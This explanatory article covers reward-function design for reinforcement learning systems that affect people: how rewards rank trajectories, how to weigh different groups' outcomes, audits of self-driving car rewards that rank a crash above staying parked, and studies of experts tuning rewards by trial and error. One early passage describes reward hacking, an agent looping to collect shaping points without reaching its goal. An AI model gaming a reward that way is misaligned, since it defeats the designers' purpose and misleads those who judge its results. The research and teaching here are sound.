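# Designing reward functions for reinforcement learning systems that affect people's lives

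## What a reward function decides, and for whom

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for what happened, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total score over time. The formula that produces the score is the reward function. RL became known for playing games such as Go, chess and StarCraft, where the rules determine who wins. Engineers have since used it to cool data centres and train chat assistants, and researchers have tried it, sometimes only in simulation, on driving, drug doses in intensive care and health workers' phone calls. These tasks have no rules that define a score, so somebody has to write the reward function, and most of the people affected by the system's actions have no part in writing it.

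### Rewards, returns and gambles

In an invented example, a system steers one ambulance through a city. Every minute it observes a situation (where the ambulance is, which roads are jammed) and picks an action (which way to turn). Its policy is the rule for picking an action in each situation, which in "deep" RL is represented by a neural network. A trajectory is one full run of situations and actions, here from the emergency call to arrival. The reward is −1 for every minute until the ambulance arrives. The return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, so an eight-minute drive has a return of −8.

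The same policy produces different trajectories on different days. Suppose the route over the drawbridge takes 4 minutes when the bridge is down and 16 when it is up, and that each happens half the time, while the ring road always takes 9. The drawbridge route then has an expected return of −10, the average of −4 and −16, and the ring road has −9. In symbols, with $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, $\tau$ for a trajectory and $\pi$ for a policy:

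$$G(\tau) = \sum_t r_t, \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G(\tau)]$$

RL searches for the policy with the highest expected return $J$, so a system trained on this reward will learn to take the ring road, even though the best single drive goes over the bridge.

None of this depends on how the training works. A reward function ranks trajectories by their returns and gambles over trajectories, such as the drawbridge route, by their expected returns. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the ranking, but adding a constant to every minute's reward can change it. If each minute on the road earns −1 and the designer adds 2, each minute earns +1, and the best policy is never to arrive.

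On this view of reward as a ranking, a reward function is aligned if it ranks trajectories, and gambles over them, as the relevant people do. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, by the RL researcher Brad Knox, uses a driving example to show that ranking the trajectories correctly is not enough. A successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50, which is the right order. But a trip with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is higher than the 0 for staying parked, so a car that maximised expected return would take the trip. The indifference point, where the two options tie, is a five-in-six chance of success. To move it to one crash in 10,000 trips, the designer would have to score a crash at about −100,000.

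The ambulance reward is flawed in a different way because it uses minutes as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome people care about, which here is presumably survival. Suppose a patient's heart has stopped and only help within five minutes will save them. Taking the ring road saves no such patients and taking the drawbridge saves half, yet the ring road has the higher expected return. Better training would only make the system take the ring road more reliably.

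Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the return while defeating the reward's purpose. In Knox's example, an agent on a grid earns +1 for every step towards a goal and 0 for any other step. It can step away and back forever, collecting +1 on every second move without reaching the goal. The designer meant the +1 as a hint about how to behave, a practice called reward shaping, but the agent can pursue the hint instead of the task. Knox's aligned version for the same grid gives −1 per step, as in the ambulance example. The return is then minus the time to the goal, so maximising its expectation minimises the average time.

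### Whose outcomes, which measure, what weight

Anyone who designs a reward function for a system that affects people's lives decides, knowingly or not, whose outcomes enter the formula, what to measure for each of those people, and how to weigh the measures against one another. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), borrowing from the researcher Seth Baum, calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation. It expresses doubt that social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, can settle them.

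A designer can easily make the first decision by accident. The ambulance system's users are the dispatchers and the crew. The affected people are everyone whose life its actions change, most of whom never touch the software. They include the patient, the drivers who pull over, and the woman across town whose nearest ambulance is now twenty minutes further away. Stakeholders also include those who build, pay for, run or regulate the system. A reward of −1 per minute until arrival counts only the patient who has already called. The designer unintentionally excluded the woman across town by writing a formula about a single trip.

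Stakeholders include companies as well as the people a system affects, so calling a system "aligned with stakeholders" tells readers little unless those stakeholders are listed. A reward function can match a company's wishes perfectly, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) warn in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that one aligned only with a corporation's financial interests could lead to the exploitation of vulnerable communities or harm users.

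Asking people directly does not get rid of proxies. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Amartya Sen (1999) points out that people who live with long deprivation often come to terms with it. They limit their desires to what seems feasible and take pleasure in small things, so a measure of satisfaction or fulfilled desires can miss much of what they lack. Residents of a district that has had slow ambulances for thirty years might well say they are content with them. Sen would rather compare what people have, or what they are able to do and be, than their states of mind. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) still lists assessing people's values as an open challenge, partly because a single action may express several values and one person's values may conflict.

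### Three ways to get the formula

The oldest way to specify a reward function is for a designer to write it by hand. This is hard to do well, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat the written function only as evidence about the reward its designer intended.

The second way is to learn the function from people's judgements, which yields a reward model. People may compare two trajectories, demonstrate the task themselves, or correct a robot with a push. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as choices. The learning system compares what the person did with what else they could have done, and assumes that people pick an option more often the higher its true reward. Switching a robot off counts as choosing to have it stop where it is rather than carry on, so the system infers that what the robot was about to do had a low reward.

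In the third way, a designer describes the goal in ordinary language and a language model writes the reward function as code.

None of these removes the three decisions, but each changes who or what makes them. With a learned reward, much depends on who recruits the judges and what question they answer. With a language model, the designer's description determines part of the answer, and the model fills in what the description leaves out. Somebody still has to check what the model filled in or accept it unread.

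### Three districts and three policies

Mathematics helps most with weighing one group's benefit against another's. Suppose the ambulance service covers three districts and is choosing between three policies for where its vehicles wait. Analysts have summarized each policy's effect on each district as a benefit score.

| Policy | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
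| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 81 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 3 | 17 | 147 | 3 |

A rule that turns several people's or groups' scores into one score is a social welfare function. The sum, the product and the minimum are all such rules. Here A has the largest sum, C the largest product and B the largest minimum, so which one ranks first depends on the rule. The scores can't determine which rule is right. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi describes the form of the social welfare function as freely chosen, according to one's ethical or political value judgements.

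Each rule has a known weakness. The sum does not reflect how well-being is distributed. In Sen's example, a person with a disability gets less well-being from each unit of income, so a planner who maximises the sum gives that person less income, on top of the disability. The minimum depends only on the worst-off person, so (5, 5, 5) and (9, 9, 5) score the same. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) describes a fix called leximin, which breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off, then the next. The product, which economists call Nash welfare, lies somewhere between the sum and the minimum. It rewards balance, but it depends heavily on what counts as zero.

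The sum is also easier to use in RL. A designer can add up the districts' rewards each minute and train on the total, because the sum of the returns equals the return of the sum. This does not work for the minimum. If a system serves district 1 in odd minutes and district 2 in even ones, the minimum reward is zero in every minute, yet both districts may end the day with equal returns. A designer who wants the minimum or the product over the whole day has to apply it to the districts' returns, which requires more than ordinary RL.

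### The missing common scale

Now suppose that the analyst for district 3 had marked benefits out of 50 where the others marked them out of 10. All of that district's scores are then five times larger. Or suppose she had counted the existing service as worth 10 points and added the new benefit on top. Nothing has changed in the district itself. These are the policies that come out ahead:

| District 3's scores | Largest sum | Largest product | Largest minimum |
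|---|---|---|---|
| As first recorded | A | C | B |
| Multiplied by 5 | B | C | C |
| Increased by 10 | A | A | A |

The pattern follows from what each rule compares. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that adding people's utilities (the economist's word for such scores) requires a common unit but no common zero point, so adding 10 did not change the winner under the sum. The minimum requires comparable levels because it depends on who is worst off, so both changes affect its result. The product's winner depends on the zero point but not on the unit. Multiplying one district's scores by 5 multiplies all three products by 5, which leaves the winner the same, but moving the zero point changes the winner from C to A.

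Watching what district 3 chooses can't show which scale is right, because all three scales predict the same behaviour in every case. Whether A, C and B score 1, 3 and 5, or 5, 15 and 25, or 11, 13 and 15, the district ranks B first, C second and A last. Choices between gambles don't help either, because on each scale the district values C exactly as much as a coin toss between A and B.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) shows that doubling one person's reward function leaves that person's best policy unchanged but can change which policy has the largest total reward across people. An observer who infers rewards from behaviour cannot tell the original function from the doubled one. Better mathematics cannot supply the missing comparison between people. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings, other than dictatorship, can meet a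 handful of mild conditions at once. Sen showed that adding information about the strength of each person's preferences does not remove the impossibility as long as nobody compares one person with another. Even a rough comparison of who is better off than whom does remove it.

Adding up scores across groups requires deciding how much a point for one group is worth against a point for another, and that can't be inferred from the choices of the people concerned. Economists have long disagreed about whether anyone is in a position to decide this. Lionel Robbins wrote in the 1930s that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", and for decades most economists gave up comparing one person's gains with another's. Harsanyi thought the difficulty was greatly exaggerated. He argued that people make such comparisons whenever they wonder which friend would get the most out of a spare concert ticket,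 and that a judgement can be mistaken and still be meaningful. But he conceded that the errors grow when the other person comes from a very different social and cultural background. That is a problem for reward design, because many designers differ in this way from the people their systems affect.

Sen adds that the comparison can often be quite crude. We can judge that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost without knowing exactly how one person's welfare compares with another's. In the example of the three districts, if a point for district 3 is worth $k$ points for the others, the sums are 18 + $k$ for A, 10 + 5$k$ for B and 14 + 3$k$ for C. All three equal 20 when $k$ is 2. A has the largest sum when $k$ is below 2, B has the largest when it is above 2, and C never leads alone. The service therefore only has to decide whether $k$ is more or less than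 2, and be able to say why.

One possible way around the problem is to rescale everyone's scores so that their worst policy gets 0 and their best gets 1. A then wins with a sum of 2. This assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, so a district choosing between a four-minute and a five-minute wait would count for as much as one choosing between an ambulance and none.

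The other is to vote. Alamdari and colleagues favour rules from social choice theory, and they score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. Rescaling a person's rewards doesn't change this score. One of the rules they adapt protects minorities by giving any fraction of the people a veto over the same fraction of the policies. Plain voting offers district 3 no such protection. With one vote per district, A beats both rivals two to one, and it would still do so if a score of 1 meant that no ambulance ever came, because rankings don't show how badly off the loser is. The choice of voting rule can also change the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example with three options in which three respectable rules produce three different winners from the same ballots.

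The best theoretical case for the sum is a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that writers on AI alignment usually appeal to it. If each person's preferences obey the standard axioms for choosing among gambles, the system's preferences do too, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the system must in effect maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. This suits RL well, since RL already maximises an expected sum. But the premises don't determine the weights, and giving district 3 a weight of 5 is equivalent to multiplying its scale by 5. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours having people with contested values bargain over terms rather than having a designer add up their preferences.

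Researchers who learn reward functions from people have mostly set aside the question of whose interests those functions should serve, and some acknowledge this. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 judgements from 50 online workers about the routes of a simulated delivery van and pooled them to learn a single reward function. In their ethical statement, they describe which stakeholders' interests an objective should serve, and how to combine them, as a critical question. They say that the paper does not address it and rests on the "convenient-but-flawed assumption" that different people's preferences can simply be combined. They gathered no demographic information, so they could not say whom the 50 workers represented. They also discarded the answers of anyone who preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it, because they judged that such a person had misunderstood the task or was not paying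 attention. That was reasonable in an experiment that had taught its subjects the dollar cost of every outcome beforehand. Outside the laboratory, people are not given such a list of costs, and a designer who discards unusual answers is deciding whose values count.

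## Self-driving cars: testing a reward function before training

Most research on RL for self-driving cars takes place in simulators, where crashes hurt nobody. The reward functions usually add up several terms, such as a point for every metre of progress and a penalty for a collision. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, tested published functions of this kind without training any cars. They calculated the returns of a few simple drives by hand and compared the resulting ranking with the one people would want.

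### People and outcomes

The stakeholders they name are passengers, consumers, taxi and ride-sharing companies, carmakers, regulators, research funders, nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and society more broadly. Many of these people will never ride in the car. The weight each group deserves may differ between manufacturers and between regions with different driving cultures, so a designer might need many reward functions, or one that takes the region as an input.

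Knox and colleagues count this as one of four difficulties. Driving also has many outcomes that matter: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects outside the vehicle, from those on other road users to those on the climate. The designer has to measure all of them and combine them into a single number. Nobody has a rigorous method for judging how well the result serves the stakeholders. Much of a drive's value also depends on how it ends, perhaps an hour after the decisions that mattered. RL systems learn slowly from such late rewards, which tempts designers to add hints about good driving along the way.

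Even a single outcome can be hard to measure. Suppose a designer scores progress as the share of the route that the car covers. A service that always drops its passengers halfway then averages 0.5 per trip, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. The authors say they would much rather have the cancellations. Penalties for breaking the law include fines, hours in court and perhaps time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. A collision count also leaves out the moment of fright a passenger may feel when the car brakes safely but late.

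### Eight checks and nineteen papers

The authors propose eight checks for finding faults in a reward function. They treat a failure on any of the first five as a fault and a failure on any of the last three as a warning.

| Check | What the designer looks for | A failure is a |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for how the car drives, not for what results | Fault |
| Mismatched preference orderings | Two drives that people would clearly rank one way and the function ranks the other way | Fault |
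| Undesired risk tolerance | Gambles that score well and that people would refuse | Fault |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in trained cars that the reward encourages | Fault |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that the formula leaves out | Fault |
| Redundant attributes | One outcome that the formula counts twice | Warning |
| Trial-and-error reward design | A formula that its designer tuned until the trained car looked right | Warning |
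| Incomplete description | A publication that omits part of the problem, such as the time limit | Warning |

They applied the checks to 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. These included every paper on RL for driving they found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues devoted to driving. For ten of the papers, they tried to reconstruct the whole problem, including the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive. Only one of the ten included all of this information, and they got the missing details for the other nine by writing to the researchers.

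### Crash or stay parked

The simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone with a stake would choose the parked car. But a reward function that gives +1 for each stretch of road and −1 for a crash can rank the crash higher, because a car that covers four stretches and then crashes has a return of +3, while the parked car has 0.

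Nine of the ten reconstructed functions allowed this comparison, and seven of those nine ranked the crash higher. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where the standards of real roads don't apply. The other six were for ordinary driving.

The best known of these is the function that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with CARLA, a free driving simulator that many researchers still use. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the car earns 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses up to 2 points for overlapping the pavement, up to 2 for overlapping the opposite lane, and 0.00002 for total collision damage. Take a one-kilometre trip on which the car reaches 60 km/h, swerves fully out of its lane at the halfway point and wrecks itself. Its return is

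$$500 + 3 - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501$$

The parked car has 0. Destroying the vehicle costs as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

Knox and colleagues often had to guess the length of a trip for these calculations, and they assumed that the car drove perfectly until it crashed. They invite readers to try other assumptions and expect the qualitative results to hold. That seems right for the CARLA function, since the crash scores higher on a trip of practically any length.

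A reward function can rank crashing and parking in the wrong order without making the trained car crash on every trip. Under the CARLA function, a successful trip scores about 1,003, so a car that can arrive safely should still do so. The wrong order matters when the car can't arrive safely. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that finds its road blocked. A human driver would wait, but the penalties for lost time can add up to more than the penalty for hitting the obstacle. One of the seven functions, by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision. If the road stays blocked for much longer than ten seconds, the car scores higher by hitting the obstacle than by waiting.

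### How much risk a trip is worth

Two functions passed this test, but ranking a certain crash below parking is a low bar. A real trip carries some probability of a crash, and a reward function also determines how high that probability may be before the car should stay where it is. With $p$ for the probability of arriving, the indifference point is where the gamble and the parked car have equal returns:

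$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

With the returns from Knox's example (+10, 0 and −50), this gives 50/60 = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car crashes once every 55 km.

Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections. Their reward function gives −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. The return is −1 for waiting out the 20-second time limit, 0.8 for a four-second crossing and −10.1 for a crash halfway across. Crossing and waiting therefore have the same expected return when the probability of success is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.83, or about one crash for every five successful crossings. The crossing is about 20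 metres long, so at that rate the car would crash about once every 0.11 km.

The time limit also affects the indifference point. With a limit of 60 seconds, which the same researchers used for intersections with a blocked view, the penalty for waiting would be 3 points instead of 1. If nothing else changed, the indifference point would fall to 0.65. A designer who extends a time limit for practical reasons may not notice that this makes crashing more acceptable.

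The strictest of the nine functions, by Cai and colleagues (2019), has an indifference point of 0.96, which corresponds to one collision every 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of drunk teenage drivers. They took the rate of police-reported collisions for US drivers aged 16 to 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much driving above the legal alcohol limit raises the risk. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as these drivers and still be acceptable under Cai and colleagues' function.

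The comparison is rough because police reports omit minor collisions that a simulator records, and crossing an intersection is more dangerous per metre than driving along a road. But neither difference seems likely to explain a factor of 2,000.

The formula can also be solved for the crash penalty that a given safety standard requires. If arriving scores +10, parking scores 0, and the designer will accept a crash probability of $q$, the crash must score $-10(1-q)/q$. The figures below assume 10 km trips and use the rough human estimates.

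| Standard of safety | Trips per crash | Score a crash needs |
|---|---|---|
| Knox's example | 6 | −50 |
| Drunk US driver aged 16 to 17 | about 200 | about −2,000 |
| US driver aged 16 to 17 | about 7,500 | about −75,000 |
| One crash in a million trips | 1,000,000 | about −10,000,000 |

### What the algorithm does to the numbers

A car may still learn to drive recklessly even if the designer sets the reward for crashing to −10,000,000. Some RL algorithms clip rewards, replacing any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, because very large rewards can make the training of a neural network unstable. If the range runs from −1 to +1, the reward for arriving changes from +10 to +1, and the reward for crashing changes from −10,000,000 to −1. The indifference point is now (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1/2, so a trip with a 51% chance of arriving has a higher expected reward than staying parked.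 Dividing every reward by ten million instead would keep them within the range and preserve the ranking, but arriving would then earn a millionth of a point, and a neural network might never learn from a reward that small.

Most RL algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying each one by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every time step until it arrives. Driving simulators often use steps of a tenth of a second. Knox calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward keeps 10% of its value after 22.9 seconds and 1% after 45.8 seconds. An action that earns +1 now but guarantees a crash 46 seconds later, with a reward of −50, therefore scores about +0.5. Liang and colleagues (2018) used $\gamma = 0.9$ with steps of the same length, so a reward falls to 10% of its value after 2.2 seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels about 37 metres.

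Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that has an end, such as a drive, because people don't value outcomes this way and because it makes returns harder to interpret. An engineer may still use a discount factor inside the algorithm to stabilise learning, but the car is then trained on something other than the stated goal. Knox and colleagues calculated undiscounted returns for the nine functions, although nearly all of the papers discounted future rewards.

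### Hints about good driving

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and thought another two arguably did. The 13 papers rewarded cars for keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or overtaking, or penalised them for changing lanes. The behaviours they encouraged often accompany good driving, but none is a reason for making a trip. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

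Real outcomes can conflict too. Rewarding fuel savings discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. But a designer who has weighted fuel and collisions correctly wants the car to trade one against the other, and the best trade raises the total value of the drive. By contrast, a car that collects more points for staying in the centre of its lane may be giving up something people value and getting nothing in return. Jaritz and colleagues, who trained their cars in the racing game, reported that the cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

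Knox and colleagues sum up the standard textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." They examined ten of the papers more closely, and eight of those used shaping. None of the eight separated the hints from the measure of success, and only two acknowledged using hints at all.

Shaping can be harmless if it follows certain forms. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published the best known of these, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the car for changes in it. Without discounting, the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

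$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A car that drives in a circle gains potential on the way out and loses the same amount on the way back, so circling earns nothing. The ranking of policies is guaranteed to stay the same only if the potential also returns to zero however the drive ends. If the potential is the number of metres covered so far, a car that crashes after 500 metres gains 500 points and loses them all when it crashes. Under the CARLA function the car keeps them, so crashing scores higher than parking. Knox cautions that designers often overlook the assumptions behind this guarantee, which comes from problems small enough to list every situation in a table.

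Hints are also relevant to a dispute about crash penalties. One side argues that the penalty must be small for the system to learn. A car crashes constantly early in training, and if it loses ten million points for every crash, the system may correctly learn that it drives too badly to set off. It then stays parked and never gets the practice it needs. On this view, a small penalty is little evidence of how much the designer minds a crash.

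Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think it justifies a low penalty in the reward function itself. A penalty chosen to get the car to practise would have to rise as the car improved, while the harm a crash does to a pedestrian doesn't depend on the car's skill. They suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or fixing the true penalty first and then softening it with a separate shaping reward that shrinks to nothing during training, so that the car ends up learning from the true penalty. This is plausible, but they list an empirical demonstration among the tasks for future research.

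### What the formulas leave out

All ten of the closely examined reward functions lacked at least one of the eight outcomes that matter in driving, according to an assessment the paper calls highly subjective. Most covered time, collisions and progress in some form. Leaving an outcome out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. For example, a function that rewards progress but ignores the passengers' experience gives a car no reason to avoid accelerating and braking violently.

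Official statistics are no substitute. California requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive per disengagement, which is when the automatic mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. It also collects a report on every collision. Each measure covers only distance and one kind of bad event, and the two can move in opposite directions. A safety driver who takes over more often lowers the miles per disengagement but probably prevents some collisions.

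Adding terms risks counting the same harm twice. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, both penalise damage to the car. Deleting either term would leave other harms or costs unpenalised, because the collision term also covers injured people and the repair term also covers ordinary wear. The paper suggests splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the car, then dropping the last part because the repair term already covers it.

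They found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, such as cars that circle forever to collect points for progress. They suspect that the designers had already noticed any such behaviour and corrected the reward function. Eight teams explained how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights by hand until the trained car drove satisfactorily. Later experiments link this practice to reward functions that fail in new settings. It also means that only the judgement of the researchers watching the simulator shaped the weights.

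### Passengers against pedestrians

The collision penalties reflect little thought about who gets hurt. Liang and colleagues deduct 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, so denting a bumper carries the same penalty as injuring a child. Cai and colleagues' penalty grows with the square of the speed, but at any given speed it is the same for a pedestrian and a static obstacle.

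Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all outcomes in money. The reward function would then estimate the change in net profit across all stakeholders, and the designer could add up the terms without inventing weights. Some outcomes are easier to convert because governments already put a price on small risks of death. The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce such a risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to lower their risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death, which is the figure the US Department of Transportation used in 2020.

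Suppose a shortcut past a school saves a passenger five minutes, and the designer prices time at $20 an hour. The saving is worth $1.67, so the shortcut breaks even if it causes one additional death per 7 million trips. Anyone can see this number and dispute it, which is much harder to do with a crash penalty of −10 that somebody chose because the car then drove nicely.

But willingness to pay rises with income, so a designer who priced each person's risk separately would have the car take more care in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. The usual reply is that government agencies avoid this by applying one value to everyone, whatever their income.

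That is an ethical decision rather than a measurement, and it makes a reduction in the risk of death count equally for everyone, which people's own willingness to pay would not do. Income can still affect the reward through its other terms. If the designer prices time by what each passenger would pay, the shortcut saves $8.33 for a passenger who would pay $100 an hour, and the break-even point moves to one death per 1.4 million trips. The children outside the school would then face five times the risk because the passenger was richer. To prevent this, the designer would also have to use one price of time for all passengers.

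Even with uniform prices, a sum over all stakeholders doesn't reflect who gains and who loses. The passenger saves five minutes by exposing the children to a risk they didn't agree to. A designer who thinks this matters has to give extra weight to people who never chose the risk, or set a limit on their risk that applies however much time is saved. Market prices can't determine that weight or limit. Some researchers have tried interviewing people about ethical driving, which is another way to find out what they would accept.

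### Driving rewards since 2020

Newer work has many of the same problems. Abouelazm and colleagues found that the simplest safety term, a fixed penalty set by the designer, was still common. The penalty is the same for a slow scrape as for a fast collision with a pedestrian. Nine of the publications they reviewed left out comfort. They also found no industry standard that defines safety in a form a reward function could use.

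*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator. Collision penalties, speed and distance from the lane centre were among the most frequent reward terms. Rewards for heading and smooth steering were also common, so reward functions still normally include hints about how to drive. One paper penalised near misses with pedestrians. Fuel, pollution and noise don't appear in the review's list of reward terms, so the listed rewards take almost no account of residents except when a car hits them.

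Designers also still set most weights by hand. *LearningFlow* (2025) describes manual design as the most common approach, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that current functions are typically weighted sums. The survey advises designers to include only the terms they need, because too many make the weights harder to tune and can send conflicting signals. This advice is compatible with the check for missing attributes if the designer removes terms that serve as hints before removing terms that measure outcomes.

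*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a function that rewards distance along the lane, with weight $\beta_d$, and speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, with weight $\beta_s$. It deducts points for straying from the lane centre, gives a bonus for finishing the route, and applies one-off penalties for crashing or leaving the road. The crash penalty is the same whatever the car hits and however fast it is going.

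Unless the algorithm discounts future rewards, the speed term is also redundant. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so adding up the speed at every step rewards the length of the trip a second time instead of encouraging speed. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the term adds $450\beta_s$ per kilometre at any speed. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway has collected $500\beta_d + 225\beta_s$ before the penalty, while a car parked in the middle of its lane has collected 0. With $\beta_d = 1$, the crash penalty has to exceed 500 for parking to score higher.

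Some researchers now use AI agents to write the code for a shaped driving reward, as in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), which judges a reward function by how often the trained car completes its task. This makes the work faster but doesn't solve the problem of risk. A crash and a failure to set off both count as 0 in a success rate, so driving with any chance of arriving, however small, scores higher on average than staying parked.

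*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that earlier safety terms were too simple for real traffic, and explores ways of ranking conflicting objectives instead of just adding them up. Abouelazm and colleagues call for a framework for validating reward functions. But neither of the two broad 2025 reviews reports repeating the comparison between crashing and parking, or calculating how much risk newer functions allow. Shaping, hand-set weights and crude collision penalties have clearly persisted. The test takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but it is unknown whether seven in nine new functions would still rank a crash above a parked car.

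## How experts write reward functions, and procedures meant to improve on it

Most people in RL adjust their reward functions until the agent behaves well, as the driving researchers did. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners at two universities and two large companies. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their most recent reward function by trial and error. Eighteen had judged it by watching the trained agent, and only two by scoring example trajectories, the method used in the checks on driving rewards. Fifteen had started from someone else's function.

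Trained behaviour depends on the learning algorithm and its settings as well as on the reward function. A designer who keeps changing the reward until the behaviour looks right may be compensating for a quirk of one algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if some alternative does worse with the algorithm and settings the designer tested, but better across the wider range that might be used.

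### Five thousand reward functions for one small task

To measure how common this is, they used a game called Hungry-Thirsty. Food lies in one corner of a small grid and water in another, and walls block some moves. In each of 200 steps, the agent can move one square, eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step, but it works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty. Drinking relieves thirst, which returns with a probability of 10% per step. The agent's score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry.

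A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The obvious choice is to copy the score, giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Many algorithms learn faster if the reward function also rewards drinking or penalises hunger, so designers may be tempted to add such hints.

Booth and colleagues built 5,196 reward functions by picking each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and removing functions that were plainly wrong. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent free of hunger. Then they changed one setting, ranked the functions again and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

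Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, which means that two reward functions picked at random kept their order only about 53 or 54 times in 100. Some of this reordering may have little to do with learning, because a different discount factor can change which policy is best under the same rewards. But changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, does not change which policy is best, and it gave a tau of only 0.11.

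Changing the whole algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers trained agents with four algorithms on 107 functions that RL experts had written, all of them correct at least when the food and water were close together. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 in five of the six comparisons between algorithms, and 0.25 in the sixth. With one function, the agent was hunger-free for 232,055 of a possible million steps when trained with DDQN and for 107 steps when trained with A2C. Thirty further trials narrowed the gap to about 139,000 steps with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C.

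These results are a problem for researchers who compare algorithms, because a reward function tuned on one algorithm gives it an unfair advantage. They also matter to anyone who runs a trained system, because an engineer who replaces the algorithm but keeps the reward function may get quite different behaviour.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

The 107 functions came from a study in which Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for the game. All had studied RL in depth or used it in research. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 struggled with a 6×6 grid, so the rest used a 4×4 grid.

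The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted function directly, so that bad luck in training couldn't affect the result. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 functions (83%) led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners, even though the instructions had said that the locations would vary. The other 16 account for the figure in Knox's talk about this work that 53% of experts wrote reward functions that failed the harder version.

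| Reward function | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game's own score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Participant 25, submitted | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Participant 23, submitted | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
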